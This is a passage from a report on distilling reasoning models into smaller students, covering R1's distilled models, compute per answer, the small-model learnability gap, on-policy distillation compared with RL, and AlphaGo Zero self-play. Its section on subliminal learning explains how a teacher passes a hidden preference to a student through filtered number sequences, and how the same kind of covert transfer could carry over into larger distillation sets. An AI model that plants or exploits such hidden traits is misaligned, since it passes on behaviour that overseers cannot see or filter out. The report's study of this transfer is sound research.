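The last column divides the arithmetic by each model's AIME score, assuming that all the models write equally long answers and that a wrong answer does no harm beyond wasted computation.

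The memory column matters most to someone with little hardware. At one byte per parameter, R1 needs 671 gigabytes, or at least nine 80-gigabyte chips, while the 32B student fits on one.

A company with many users can already spread R1's parameters over many chips and answer requests in large batches. Arithmetic then accounts for more of the running cost, and the 32B student uses only 14% less arithmetic than R1 per token, or 5% less per correct answer. The 70B student would need nearly twice as much as R1. To free chips for research, such a company would need the 14B student or a smaller one, or a student that is itself a mixture of experts. The 14B student seems to offer the best tradeoff of the six, with 87% of R1's AIME score and less than half its arithmetic per correct answer.

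### The cost of long answers

Reasoning makes answers longer, and a student trained on a teacher's reasoning traces also learns to write long answers. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. A 1.5B student that writes as many tokens as R1 would use about as much computation per answer as a 19B model that writes as many as GPT-4o.

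A developer that wants a cheap model has to choose between a small student that reasons at length and a larger one that answers directly. Boizard and colleagues compared these options using one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They had it answer every question both ways, and trained two versions of each student, one on the direct answers and one on the answers with traces. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the main training set had 1.3 million examples on general subjects.

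At equal size, reasoning usually won. These are the average scores on mathematics problems where the student has to write out an answer, not choose from a list:

| Student | Trained on direct answers | Trained on reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 |

The 3B student with reasoning beat the 14B student without it, but Boizard and colleagues found that reasoning answers on such tasks were about seven times as long. By the 2N rule, the 3B student therefore uses about one and a half times as much arithmetic per answer as the 14B student, though it needs only about a fifth of the memory.

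At equal compute, students trained on direct answers did as well as or better than reasoning students in most settings. On multiple-choice questions, reasoning answers were 10 to 15 times as long, and the gain rarely justified the extra compute. In one case, a 7B direct-answer student matched a 3B reasoning student on general multiple-choice questions with a fifth of the training compute. Reasoning justified its extra inference compute only on open-ended tasks, and only in students of about 7B and above. The paper is inconsistent about training compute. According to one passage, no reasoning student of any size matched a direct-answer student trained with equal compute, but according to another, reasoning students of 7B and above did so on open-ended tasks.

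Part of the waste comes from failed attempts. At every model size, wrong answers had traces 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones, and small students were wrong more often. Boizard and colleagues cut off long traces to save compute, but this also lowered accuracy.

Changing the mix of training data worked better. Students that trained on direct answers first and on traces for the last quarter of the examples got most of the benefit of full reasoning training with a fraction of the compute. When the researchers shuffled direct answers and traces together, with traces making up a quarter to half of the set, the students improved at mathematics and still wrote short answers. When traces made up more than half, the students switched to long reasoning on everything.

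Equal-compute comparisons have a limit, because for the hardest problems a direct answer may not be an alternative at any price a developer would pay. DeepSeek found that taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers barely raised its score on contest problems, even though the 16 answers together were longer than one answer from R1. Independent attempts can't build on one another, whereas a model writing a single long trace can notice a mistake and correct it.

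### The learnability gap

Very small students may learn less from long traces than from short ones. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) call this the small model learnability gap in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems and varied the teacher. The long traces came from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and the short ones from the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. In a separate test, they compared two ordinary teachers, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The table gives each student's average on five mathematics tests.

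| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
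| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Long traces hurt all five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer and helped all the larger ones. Using a larger teacher, which is closer to the general capacity gap than using longer traces, hurt only the three smallest students.

The gap depends on prior training as well as size. A 1.5B model with extra mathematics training had a much smaller gap than the ordinary 1.5B model, which led the researchers to suspect that small students lack the background knowledge to follow a long argument. The 3B Qwen student also did better on a mix of long and short traces than on either kind alone, scoring 45.9 with one long trace for every four short ones.

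The threshold of 3 billion parameters may not hold generally, because small students may just need more examples. In Boizard and colleagues' experiment, which used 1.3 million examples instead of 7,500, a 1.5B student gained almost 20 points in mathematics from traces and the 0.5B student gained five. Li, Yue and colleagues may also have widened the gap by having each student pick its most likely token at every step during testing. DeepSeek avoided this setting because it makes reasoning models repeat themselves more.

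*Solving Without Stopping* (2026), a study of on-policy distillation, found that students without earlier reasoning training scored below chance on GPQA Diamond because they often hit the length limit before answering. Distillation raised scores at all three sizes tested, but only the 4B student ended above chance, rising from 15.7% to 39.7%.

### Imitating style and imitating method

Two years before R1, the evidence was against this kind of imitation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. The students picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. Human raters judged them competitive with ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had closed almost none of the gap with it on tasks that the training answers did not cover well.

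R1's students also learned a style, in a sense. Li, Yue and colleagues looked for the tokens whose rank among the student's predictions changed most after training on long traces, and found mainly words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". These words are also part of the reasoning, since a model that writes "wait" is about to check its last step. Students couldn't copy this habit from ChatGPT's short answers, but those that learn it from long traces can use it on problems their teacher never solved for them.

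The result was still surprising, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *The Trace Is the Teacher*, because a student that trains only on its teacher's text never practises continuing from its own mistakes. Theory suggests that its errors should pile up over thousands of tokens. A plausible reason they didn't is that R1's traces contain false starts and corrections, so the students trained on many examples of recovering from an error.

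An experiment in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) also suggests that traces transfer a method more than knowledge. It compares six training mixtures labelled from 500 × 128 to 16k × 4. The two numbers always multiply to 64,000, so they probably stand for the number of problems and the number of traces per problem. Average scores on five mathematics tests varied little across the mixtures, from 43.8 to 44.4 for a 4B student, 38.9 to 39.3 for a 7B student and 26.5 to 28.0 for a 1.7B student. The 1.7B student did best with the 500-problem mixture. If that reading of the labels is right, using 32 times as many different problems did not noticeably improve these students' scores.

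### Facts and unfamiliar tasks

Learning a method of reasoning does not teach a model facts. DeepSeek published no test of its students' factual recall, so the clearest evidence is indirect and comes from scores it quotes for OpenAI's o1 and the cheaper o1-mini. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, o1 scored 79.2 and o1-mini scored 63.6. On SimpleQA, a test of short questions about obscure facts, o1 scored 47.0 and o1-mini scored 7.0. OpenAI has not said whether o1-mini is a distilled model, but the comparison shows that a cheaper model can keep most of the mathematical ability while losing most of the factual recall.

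Newer models show a similar pattern. With a method that spends extra compute on each question, VibeThinker-3B scores 97.1 on AIME 2026 and 72.9 on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.6-27B scores about the same in mathematics but 15 points higher on GPQA Diamond's science questions. *VibeThinker-3B* concludes that a 3B model can rank among the best models on many tasks with checkable answers, but has not fully replaced large general-purpose models.

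We would expect the same of DeepSeek's students based on the information argument, since 92% of their training text was mathematics and code. Almost all their other knowledge had to come from their earlier training by Alibaba or Meta. Web search could supply some of the missing facts, and DeepSeek expected it to raise even R1's own GPQA score.

Training on traces can also make a student worse at tasks outside the training data. Boizard and colleagues repeated their experiment with 300,000 examples, all of them in mathematics, and then tested the students on general tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

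| Student | Open-ended, direct answers | Open-ended, traces | Multiple choice, direct answers | Multiple choice, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.8 | 8.2 | 45.7 | 30.8 |
| 1.5B | 50.8 | 38.3 | 62.9 | 54.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 48.6 | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| 7B | 66.5 | 60.4 | 76.5 | 83.2 |
| 14B | 70.8 | 69.2 | 81.5 | 90.3 |

Both versions of each student saw the same mathematics problems, so the subject alone can't explain the losses. Learning to reason at length about mathematics interfered with other tasks, severely in the smallest students and hardly at all in the 14B student. The 1.5B reasoning student scored 60.5 on the open-ended tasks when trained on the general set, compared with 38.3 when trained on mathematics, so broader data removes most of the problem.

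DeepSeek's set lies between these two, with general tasks making up 22% of its samples but only 6% of its tokens. Nearly all its samples are single exchanges, and DeepSeek warned that this might limit R1 in longer conversations. R1 was also weaker than V3 at calling software functions, handling complex role-play and producing structured data. The students trained on the same samples and probably share these weaknesses, but the tests DeepSeek chose for them would not have revealed this.

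### Traits inherited through unrelated data

A student can also pick up things that nobody meant to teach it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through text that has nothing to do with it. The experiment runs as follows:

1. Instruct a teacher to love, say, cats.
2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Remove every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
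4. Train a copy of the original model on what remains, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. The effect appeared reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for a few animals with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Filtering out mentions of the trait can't prevent it, because there are none to remove. When the journal Nature published the study in 2026, Nature Asia noted that the mechanism was still unclear and that the researchers had tested only simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees.

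The effect depends on several conditions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied open models trained with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes a model's original weights W₀ and learns only a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the strength of the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. At baseline, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the figure was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead.

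The student also needed the same system prompt in training and testing. At rank 32, removing the standard prompt ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…") from the test reduced the figure from 50% to 13%. Nief and colleagues therefore regard the effect as fragile. They could not check the strongest original results because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

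More data may make the transfer stronger. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measured signal of a teacher's trait rose from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 8.5 with 60,000. The signal was weaker, but still present, without the first token in each example where teacher and student would have differed. DeepSeek's students trained on 800,000 examples, far more than either experiment used.

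The leading explanation requires teacher and student to start from the same weights. DeepSeek's students do not meet this condition, because they started from Qwen and Llama. R1 itself does, because DeepSeek made it by training its base model on traces from an earlier version built on the same base. However, *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment in which biases passed between model families through a set of concise answers.

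## Experiments comparing on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's student models trained on R1's text, so they never practised recovering from their own mistakes. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being an unrecoverable mistake, a student would complete fewer than 1% of its 5,000-token answers without making one (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). The corrections in R1's traces probably helped, but they were corrections of R1's mistakes, which may differ from a small student's.

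RL avoids this problem because the model trains on its own attempts, but each attempt provides little feedback. In GRPO, the version of RL in most of the comparisons below, the model attempts each question several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, every token in those two gets +0.75 and every token in the other six gets −0.25, including the sensible tokens. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

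In on-policy distillation, the student model generates its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning (RL), but a teacher model scores each token. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares RL to playing chess and being told only who won, training on the teacher's text to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your moves.

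### The algorithm

1. The student writes an answer, and the training program records the probability p_S that it gave each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads the answer in one forward pass, which yields the probability p_T that it would have given each of those tokens.
3. Each token's reward is ln p_T − ln p_S.
4. The update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely, in proportion to the reward.
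5. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

In an invented example, the student is asked "Pens cost £2 for a pack of three. How much do 12 pens cost?" and writes "12 × 2 = 24". The last column shows what GRPO would assign to the same tokens if two of eight attempts were right.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Reward from distillation | Reward from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.06 | −0.25 |
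| × | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| = | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| 24 | 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 | −0.25 |

The large penalty falls on the multiplication sign, where the answer went wrong. The final "24" gets none because it correctly continues "12 × 2 =". Thinking Machines Lab saw the same pattern in a real answer, where the teacher penalized the phrases that led the student to the wrong conclusion but not the conclusion itself.

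The student's average reward at each position is the reverse KL described earlier with a minus sign, so raising the reward lowers the divergence. Suppose the student's only other option after "12" was a division sign, which the student gave a probability of 0.40 and the teacher 0.95. Choosing it would have earned +0.87, and the average reward at that position would be 0.60 × (−2.48) + 0.40 × 0.87 = −1.14.

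Each reward affects only its own token, although an early token also influences everything after it. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, show that ignoring that later influence biases the training but makes it much less noisy. For an answer of T tokens, the upper bound on the variance of the update grows as T² instead of T⁴.

Like soft labels, the standard method needs the teacher's probabilities. It also uses more compute per token than RL. In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) count 10N_S operations per token for RL, where N_S is the student's parameter count: 2N_S to write the token, 2N_S to recompute its probability and 6N_S to update the student. Distillation adds 2N_T for a teacher with N_T parameters. With an 8B student and a 32B teacher, distillation takes 144 billion operations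 per token and RL takes 80 billion. Distillation can therefore save compute only if the student learns from far fewer tokens than it would in RL.

### The Qwen3 comparison

The tenfold saving that Hugging Face attributed to the Qwen3 developers comes from a single experiment. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) took an 8B student model already trained on text from its teachers and trained it further using only mathematics and code questions, once with on-policy distillation and once with reinforcement learning.

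| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| + RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning on every test, with a tenth of the GPU hours. Yang and colleagues do not itemize the hours, so it is unclear whether they include running the teacher. They almost certainly exclude training the teacher, since the teachers for the small Qwen3 models were the company's 32B and 235B models.

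Yang and colleagues also argue that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, while RL only made it more reliable. With 64 attempts per problem, the student solved 90.0% of AIME 2024 problems at least once, both before further training and after RL, and 93.3% after distillation. The evidence is weak because this is a gain of one problem on a 30-problem test, and the gain on AIME 2025 was also one problem.

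### The Thinking Machines replication

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result with open tools. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 questions with answers from a 32B reasoning model, which raised its score on AIME 2024 to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%.

The company did not run RL for this comparison. Its baseline was more training on the teacher's text, which it estimated would reach 70% at about 2 million questions if the trend held. It judged that the 17,920 GPU hours of RL in the Qwen3 experiment would cost about the same as that hypothetical run. Its table of operations, converted here to exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations), gives these costs:

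| Stage | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| First 400,000 questions | 850 | 380 |
| Continuing to 2 million (extrapolated) | 3,400 | 1,500 |
| On-policy distillation | 84 | 82 |

The middle row must cover only the additional 1.6 million questions, because 380 exaFLOPs for 400,000 questions scales to 1,520 exaFLOPs for 1.6 million. The savings depend on which entries are included.

| What the comparison includes | More teacher text | On-policy distillation | Saving |
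|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's scoring, but not its writing | 1,500 | 166 | 9-fold |
| Teacher's scoring and writing | 4,900 | 166 | 30-fold |
| First row plus the student's initial training | 1,880 | 546 | 3.4-fold |
| Second row plus all the initial training | 6,130 | 1,396 | 4.4-fold |

The first two rows reproduce the company's figures. The 9-fold saving applies when someone has already published the teacher's answers, and the 30-fold saving applies when the developer has to generate them. The company also estimates an 18-fold saving in GPU hours, because scoring runs efficiently in parallel. That number matches 1,500/82, which leaves out the compute used for scoring.

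All of the company's figures leave out training on the first 400,000 questions, which took seven times as much compute as the on-policy stage, counting the compute the teacher used to write its answers. Including that first stage reduces the saving to about fourfold. This is still a large saving, but it comes from comparing two kinds of distillation, and one of the two runs never took place.

The table counts compute for a 32B teacher, but the actual run used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Scoring with the 8B model would take 21 exaFLOPs instead of 84, and the savings would rise from 9-fold and 30-fold to about 15-fold and 48-fold.

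The substitution also meant that the student learned from a more fully trained version of itself, because Alibaba made Qwen3-8B from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model Thinking Machines Lab used as its student. The run is therefore weak evidence that a much larger model can pass on its ability in this way.

### Distilling an RL-trained model into its starting point

Thinking Machines Lab also compared distillation with RL directly. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with RL, then distilled the trained model into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. RL took 70 steps to reach its final AIME score, and distillation reached the same score in fewer than 10.

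The company estimates that on-policy distillation takes 7 to 10 times fewer steps than RL and 50 to 100 times less compute. Compute falls by more than steps because the answers are shorter and the batches smaller. The answers can be shorter because a teacher can score an unfinished one, whereas RL can check an answer only after the student finishes it.

After distillation on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME. It can't have learned the answers to AIME problems from one calculus problem, so it must have learned a general way of solving problems.

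Thinking Machines Lab explains the difference by saying that RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy. A student that learns from the finished model can learn the final strategy without the intermediate ones. By this account, distillation reduces the compute needed to copy a discovery, but someone still has to do the search first.

### Paying for the teacher

Liu and colleagues repeated this test with a 4B student. RL needed 10.1 exaFLOPs to reach 33.9% on a set of competition problems. A fresh copy of the student, distilled from that RL-trained model, reached the same score with 1.6 exaFLOPs, or 0.2 when it made one attempt per question instead of eight. The lower figure is about one-fiftieth of the compute RL used, but it excludes training the teacher. Including that brings the total to 10.3 exaFLOPs, slightly more than RL alone, for a student that only matches the teacher's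 score.

Training the teacher can also take most of the compute on agent tasks, where a model acts in many steps. In *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026), training a teacher with RL and distilling it into a 1.7B student took 1,217 GPU hours on a simulated science task, including 1,169 to train the teacher. A different distillation method with a ready-made teacher took 281 GPU hours, and its student succeeded on 46% of tasks, compared with 39% for the first student.

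Training teachers is easier to justify when one student combines the abilities of several. Liu and colleagues used RL to train one specialist in mathematics and another in code, using 10.7 exaFLOPs in total. Distilling both into one student took another 0.55 exaFLOPs and preserved both abilities. The student matched a single model trained by RL on both subjects, and the whole process used 42% less compute. With four subjects, it used 32% less.

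This is the clearest case in these experiments of distillation saving total compute, and developers of several flagship models use the same approach. It supports the claim that distillation can make progress cheaper, but RL still produced all the abilities that the student combined.

### RL usually wins at equal compute

When the teacher was a separate, ready-made model, Liu and colleagues found that RL generally did better for the same compute. They trained a 1.7B student with teachers of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Every distillation run ended below RL in mathematics, despite using 1.4 to 4.7 times as much compute. The results for a 4B student on code were more lopsided:

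| Training | Best score on LiveCodeBench | ExaFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 46.4% | 0.6 |
| Distillation, 8B teacher | 36.7% | 45.7 |
| Distillation, 32B teacher | 28.7% | 68.7 |

These comparisons count the teacher's scoring but not its training, which favours distillation. Changing the learning rate, batch size, student size or training software did not reverse the ranking of the methods. Reducing attempts per question from eight to one reversed it in mathematics, but not on code or mixed subjects.

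Liu and colleagues selected questions that the student had failed in all 32 attempts and the teacher had solved more than 60% of the time. RL did better than distillation on new questions of the same kind, even though RL has few successes to learn from on such questions and distillation should therefore have its best chance there.

Distillation did outperform reinforcement learning on separate competition problems after training on questions the teacher answered poorly. This result and the single-question test suggest that the student learns general habits from the teacher more than solutions to particular problems.

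These results are hard to reconcile with the Qwen3 experiment, though the choice of teacher explains part of the difference. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that a teacher had to reason in a similar way to the student and have an ability that the student's earlier training had not already offered. The student was the 1.5B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. It learned nothing from DeepSeek's 7B distillation of R1, though the 7B model scored much higher. Both had trained on the same 800,000 samples, so the larger model may have had little new to teach. When the teacher was instead a 1.5B model made by further RL on the student itself, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them, although this teacher scored slightly lower than the 7B model.

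Li, Zuo and colleagues then reversed the roles and made the RL-trained 1.5B model the student. Distillation from the 7B teacher lowered the student's performance to roughly its level before RL, even though the teacher scored slightly higher than the RL-trained model. A teacher's benchmark score is therefore a poor predictor of how distillation will affect a student.

In the Qwen3 experiment, earlier training on the teachers' text had probably brought the student's reasoning close to theirs. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that a 1.7B student did much better when it trained on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation. But such training is not always enough. Liu and colleagues trained a 4B student on answers from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, then used the same model as the teacher for on-policy distillation. Distillation lowered the student's score on competition problems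 from 51% to about 36%, while RL raised it to 58%.

Liu and colleagues also failed to reproduce Thinking Machines Lab's result when they used the company's own software and a newer 9B model. After 40 steps, the student scored 1.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 54.2% for RL. The test was not an exact repetition, because it used 64 questions per step while the original run used about 510 (77,000 questions over 150 steps). The company had warned that a student unfamiliar with its teacher's behaviour needs much larger batches. Even so, the method collapsed under near-default settings, which shows that it is fragile.

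### Failures on long answers

Most of the collapsed students no longer finished their answers. In the 9B run, almost 99% of answers hit the limit of 16,384 tokens. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, students wrote 28,000 to 30,000 tokens per answer, while their teachers wrote about 12,000 to 13,000 on the same problems. Longer answers also increase the compute needed for every training step.

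A concise teacher can reverse this effect. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), which tests a hybrid of the two methods, a 4B student quickly learned from its 8B teacher to write shorter answers. After the early stage, its training steps took less time than plain RL steps, even including the teacher's scoring.

One cause of runaway answers is that the teacher's scores become less useful as the text gets longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off long student answers at various points and had the teacher finish them. When the cut came after 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000, the difference was only 2 points, because the text was by then so unlike the teacher's own.

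The same experiments varied the maximum length of the student's answers. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training. With the longest limit, the student's answers first became erratic at the end, and the problem then spread towards the beginning.

Fu and colleagues describe three faults in the version of the method that scores only the token the student chose:

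- **Uneven rewards.** Most tokens get a negative reward, so a few positive ones, often filler words, have too much influence.
- **Misplaced agreement.** A student that has written "wait" ten times in a row will probably write it again, and the teacher, reading the same text, also expects another "wait". The two agree, so the student gets little or no penalty for the loop.
- **Mismatched tokens.** Teacher and student may split the same text differently. If the student builds the marker that opens its reasoning from different pieces than the teacher expects, the teacher penalizes a correct marker.

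Their main remedy is to compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. They combine this with top-p sampling, which stops the student from generating very unlikely tokens, and with masking, which leaves the mismatched markers out of the loss. They tested these methods on a 7B student.

| Model | Average on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
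| Student before distillation | 28.2 |
| Standard method | 36.4 |
| Standard method with masking | 40.7 |
| 32-token comparison with top-p sampling | 41.7 |
| The same with masking | 41.5 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

Masking alone provided most of the improvement, so much of the trouble in this case came from mismatched vocabularies rather than a deeper flaw in the method. On AIME 2024, the 32-token comparison beat the standard method only with top-p sampling. The student scored 23.6 with it and 17.7 without it, compared with 20.4 for the standard method. The best student closed only about half of the gap to its teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues, and separately Liu and colleagues, found little benefit from comparing more than one token in their own setups.

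*Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) proposes a simpler precaution. Training starts with only the first part of each answer and lengthens that part at regular intervals. The student therefore learns to match its teacher on short text, where the scores are reliable, before it attempts long text.

Agent tasks are harder still, because one attempt can involve many rounds of actions and results. *TurnOPD* (2026) points out that most distillation methods treat an attempt as one long response, and cites alternatives that lengthen tasks gradually or weight each step separately. Attempts also take a long time to finish. In *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) store the histories of earlier attempts and have the current student write only the next response from a stored point, so one attempt can be used for several updates.

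This reintroduces the problem that on-policy distillation was meant to solve, because histories from the teacher alone don't contain the student's mistakes. But the teacher's guidance is less reliable in histories that include more of those mistakes. Hou and colleagues designed a method to balance coverage of the student's mistakes against the teacher's reliability, and it beat ordinary on-policy distillation on software engineering and research tasks.

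In other agent experiments, reported in *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026), adding on-policy self-distillation to RL lowered the average score from 49.7 to 43.1 and raised the training time from 837 to 996 GPU hours. The teacher was a version of the student itself, so this result does not rule out gains from a stronger teacher.

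## Experiments in which students surpass their teachers

A model can improve greatly by learning from a version of itself, as long as something makes the teacher better than the student. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). It started from random moves, copied no human games and became far stronger than any human player. Google DeepMind (2017), which built the program, described it as its own teacher.

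AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, it runs the network thousands of times to search through likely moves and replies, which produces better moves than the network would choose alone.
2. The network trains to predict the moves that the search preferred and the results of the games.
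3. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which makes the search stronger too.

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a 400-point gap means the stronger player is favored ten to one. The human ratings below and the rating of the first AlphaGo's network come from *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026).

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
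| AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat champion Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| Top human professionals | about 3,600 to 3,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| The first AlphaGo's network without search | about 2,200 |

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. Without search, however, its final network would lose to a top professional about 96% to 99% of the time, if their Elo ratings are accurate.

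In each round, the network was weaker than the network-plus-search system that trained it, but stronger than the previous round's network. The gain came from the computation used for search and from the rules of Go, which determine who won each game. This is the extra-computation exception to the information argument. The process ended after 40 days and 29 million games, when the network could no longer get much better at predicting the results of its own search.

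*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) showed that the method worked for chess and shogi as well as Go. In 100-game matches, the resulting program, AlphaZero, lost no games to the chess program Stockfish and eight to the shogi program Elmo.

### Repeating the cycle with language models

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that language models might improve in the same way. A developer would start with an ordinary model such as GPT-4o and amplify it by having it reason at length, as o1 and R1 do. The developer would then train a new model to give the same final answers without writing out the reasoning. If the new model could also reason at length, it would start from a better point, and the cycle could repeat. Each round might take much less time than pretraining a new model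 from scratch on a large body of text, so progress could speed up substantially.

Ord is unsure whether this would work. The process might soon reach a plateau, or need a much larger model at every round to learn from the previous one's results. The rounds might be too slow or too numerous, and the engineering could take years. Results in Go can also be checked perfectly, and those in mathematics and programming almost as well. For essays, Ord suggests generating many, editing them over several rounds and keeping the best, but the model would have to judge their quality itself.

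DeepSeek's students learned to write R1's long reasoning as well as its answers, so they don't test this idea. They became better at reasoning, but nobody showed that they no longer needed to write it out.

### Small teachers and larger students

AlphaGo Zero's teacher was always stronger than its student because the teacher used search. Weak-to-strong distillation does the opposite, using a small teacher to train a larger student. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, using five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

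The researchers first gave all five models the same basic training in following instructions. They then trained a copy of each with RL on 14,800 mathematics problems to serve as a teacher, and used the versions without RL as students. Every teacher taught every student by on-policy distillation, which made 25 pairs, ten of them with a student larger than its teacher. Scores are the share of about 6,300 held-out problems that a model solved at the best point in each run.

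In all ten of those pairs, the student ended with a higher score than its teacher. The following formula summarizes the results:

1 − G = 0.97 · S^(−0.30) · T^(0.27) · (1 − G_T)^(0.95)

- G is the student's best score, so 1 − G is the share of problems it still gets wrong.
- S is the student's size in billions of parameters.
- T is the teacher's size in billions, but a teacher larger than the student counts as being the student's size.
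- G_T is the teacher's score. If the teacher is larger than the student, it is the score of a teacher of the student's size.

For the 14B student of the 0.5B teacher, which scored 39.8%, the formula gives

1 − G = 0.97 × 14^(−0.30) × 0.5^(0.27) × 0.602^(0.95) = 0.97 × 0.453 × 0.829 × 0.618 = 0.225,

or a score of 77.5%. The observed score was 77.7%. This pair was among the data used to fit the formula, so the match alone proves little. But when Bao and colleagues fitted the formula without any of the 14B students, it still predicted their scores to within about half a percentage point on average.

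With these exponents, halving the teacher's error nearly halves the student's, while doubling the student's size reduces its error by about 19%. The cap on the teacher's size reflects the capacity gap. The 0.5B student, for example, reached 40.8% with the 3B teacher but only 37.7% with the 14B teacher.

The positive exponent on T is more surprising, because it implies that of two teachers with the same score, the smaller one is better. To test this, Bao and colleagues taught the 7B student with an early RL checkpoint of the 3B teacher, which scored 66.0%. The formula predicted 74.1% for the student, which reached 73.8%. The fully trained 1.5B teacher scored lower, at 63.6%, but its 7B student reached 77.5%.

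A likely explanation is that the student mainly learns what RL added to the teacher. RL added about 25 points to the 1.5B teacher's score but only about 13 to the early 3B teacher's. The rest of the 3B teacher's score came from general ability, which a 7B student already had.

### How a weak teacher can hold a student back

A variant of the method supports this explanation. It rewards each token according to how much RL changed the teacher's probability for it, rather than by comparing the teacher with the student. Suppose a student gives the right next step a probability of 0.60, and RL raised its small teacher's probability for that step from 0.10 to 0.30.

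| Method | Reward | Effect on the right step |
|---|---|---|
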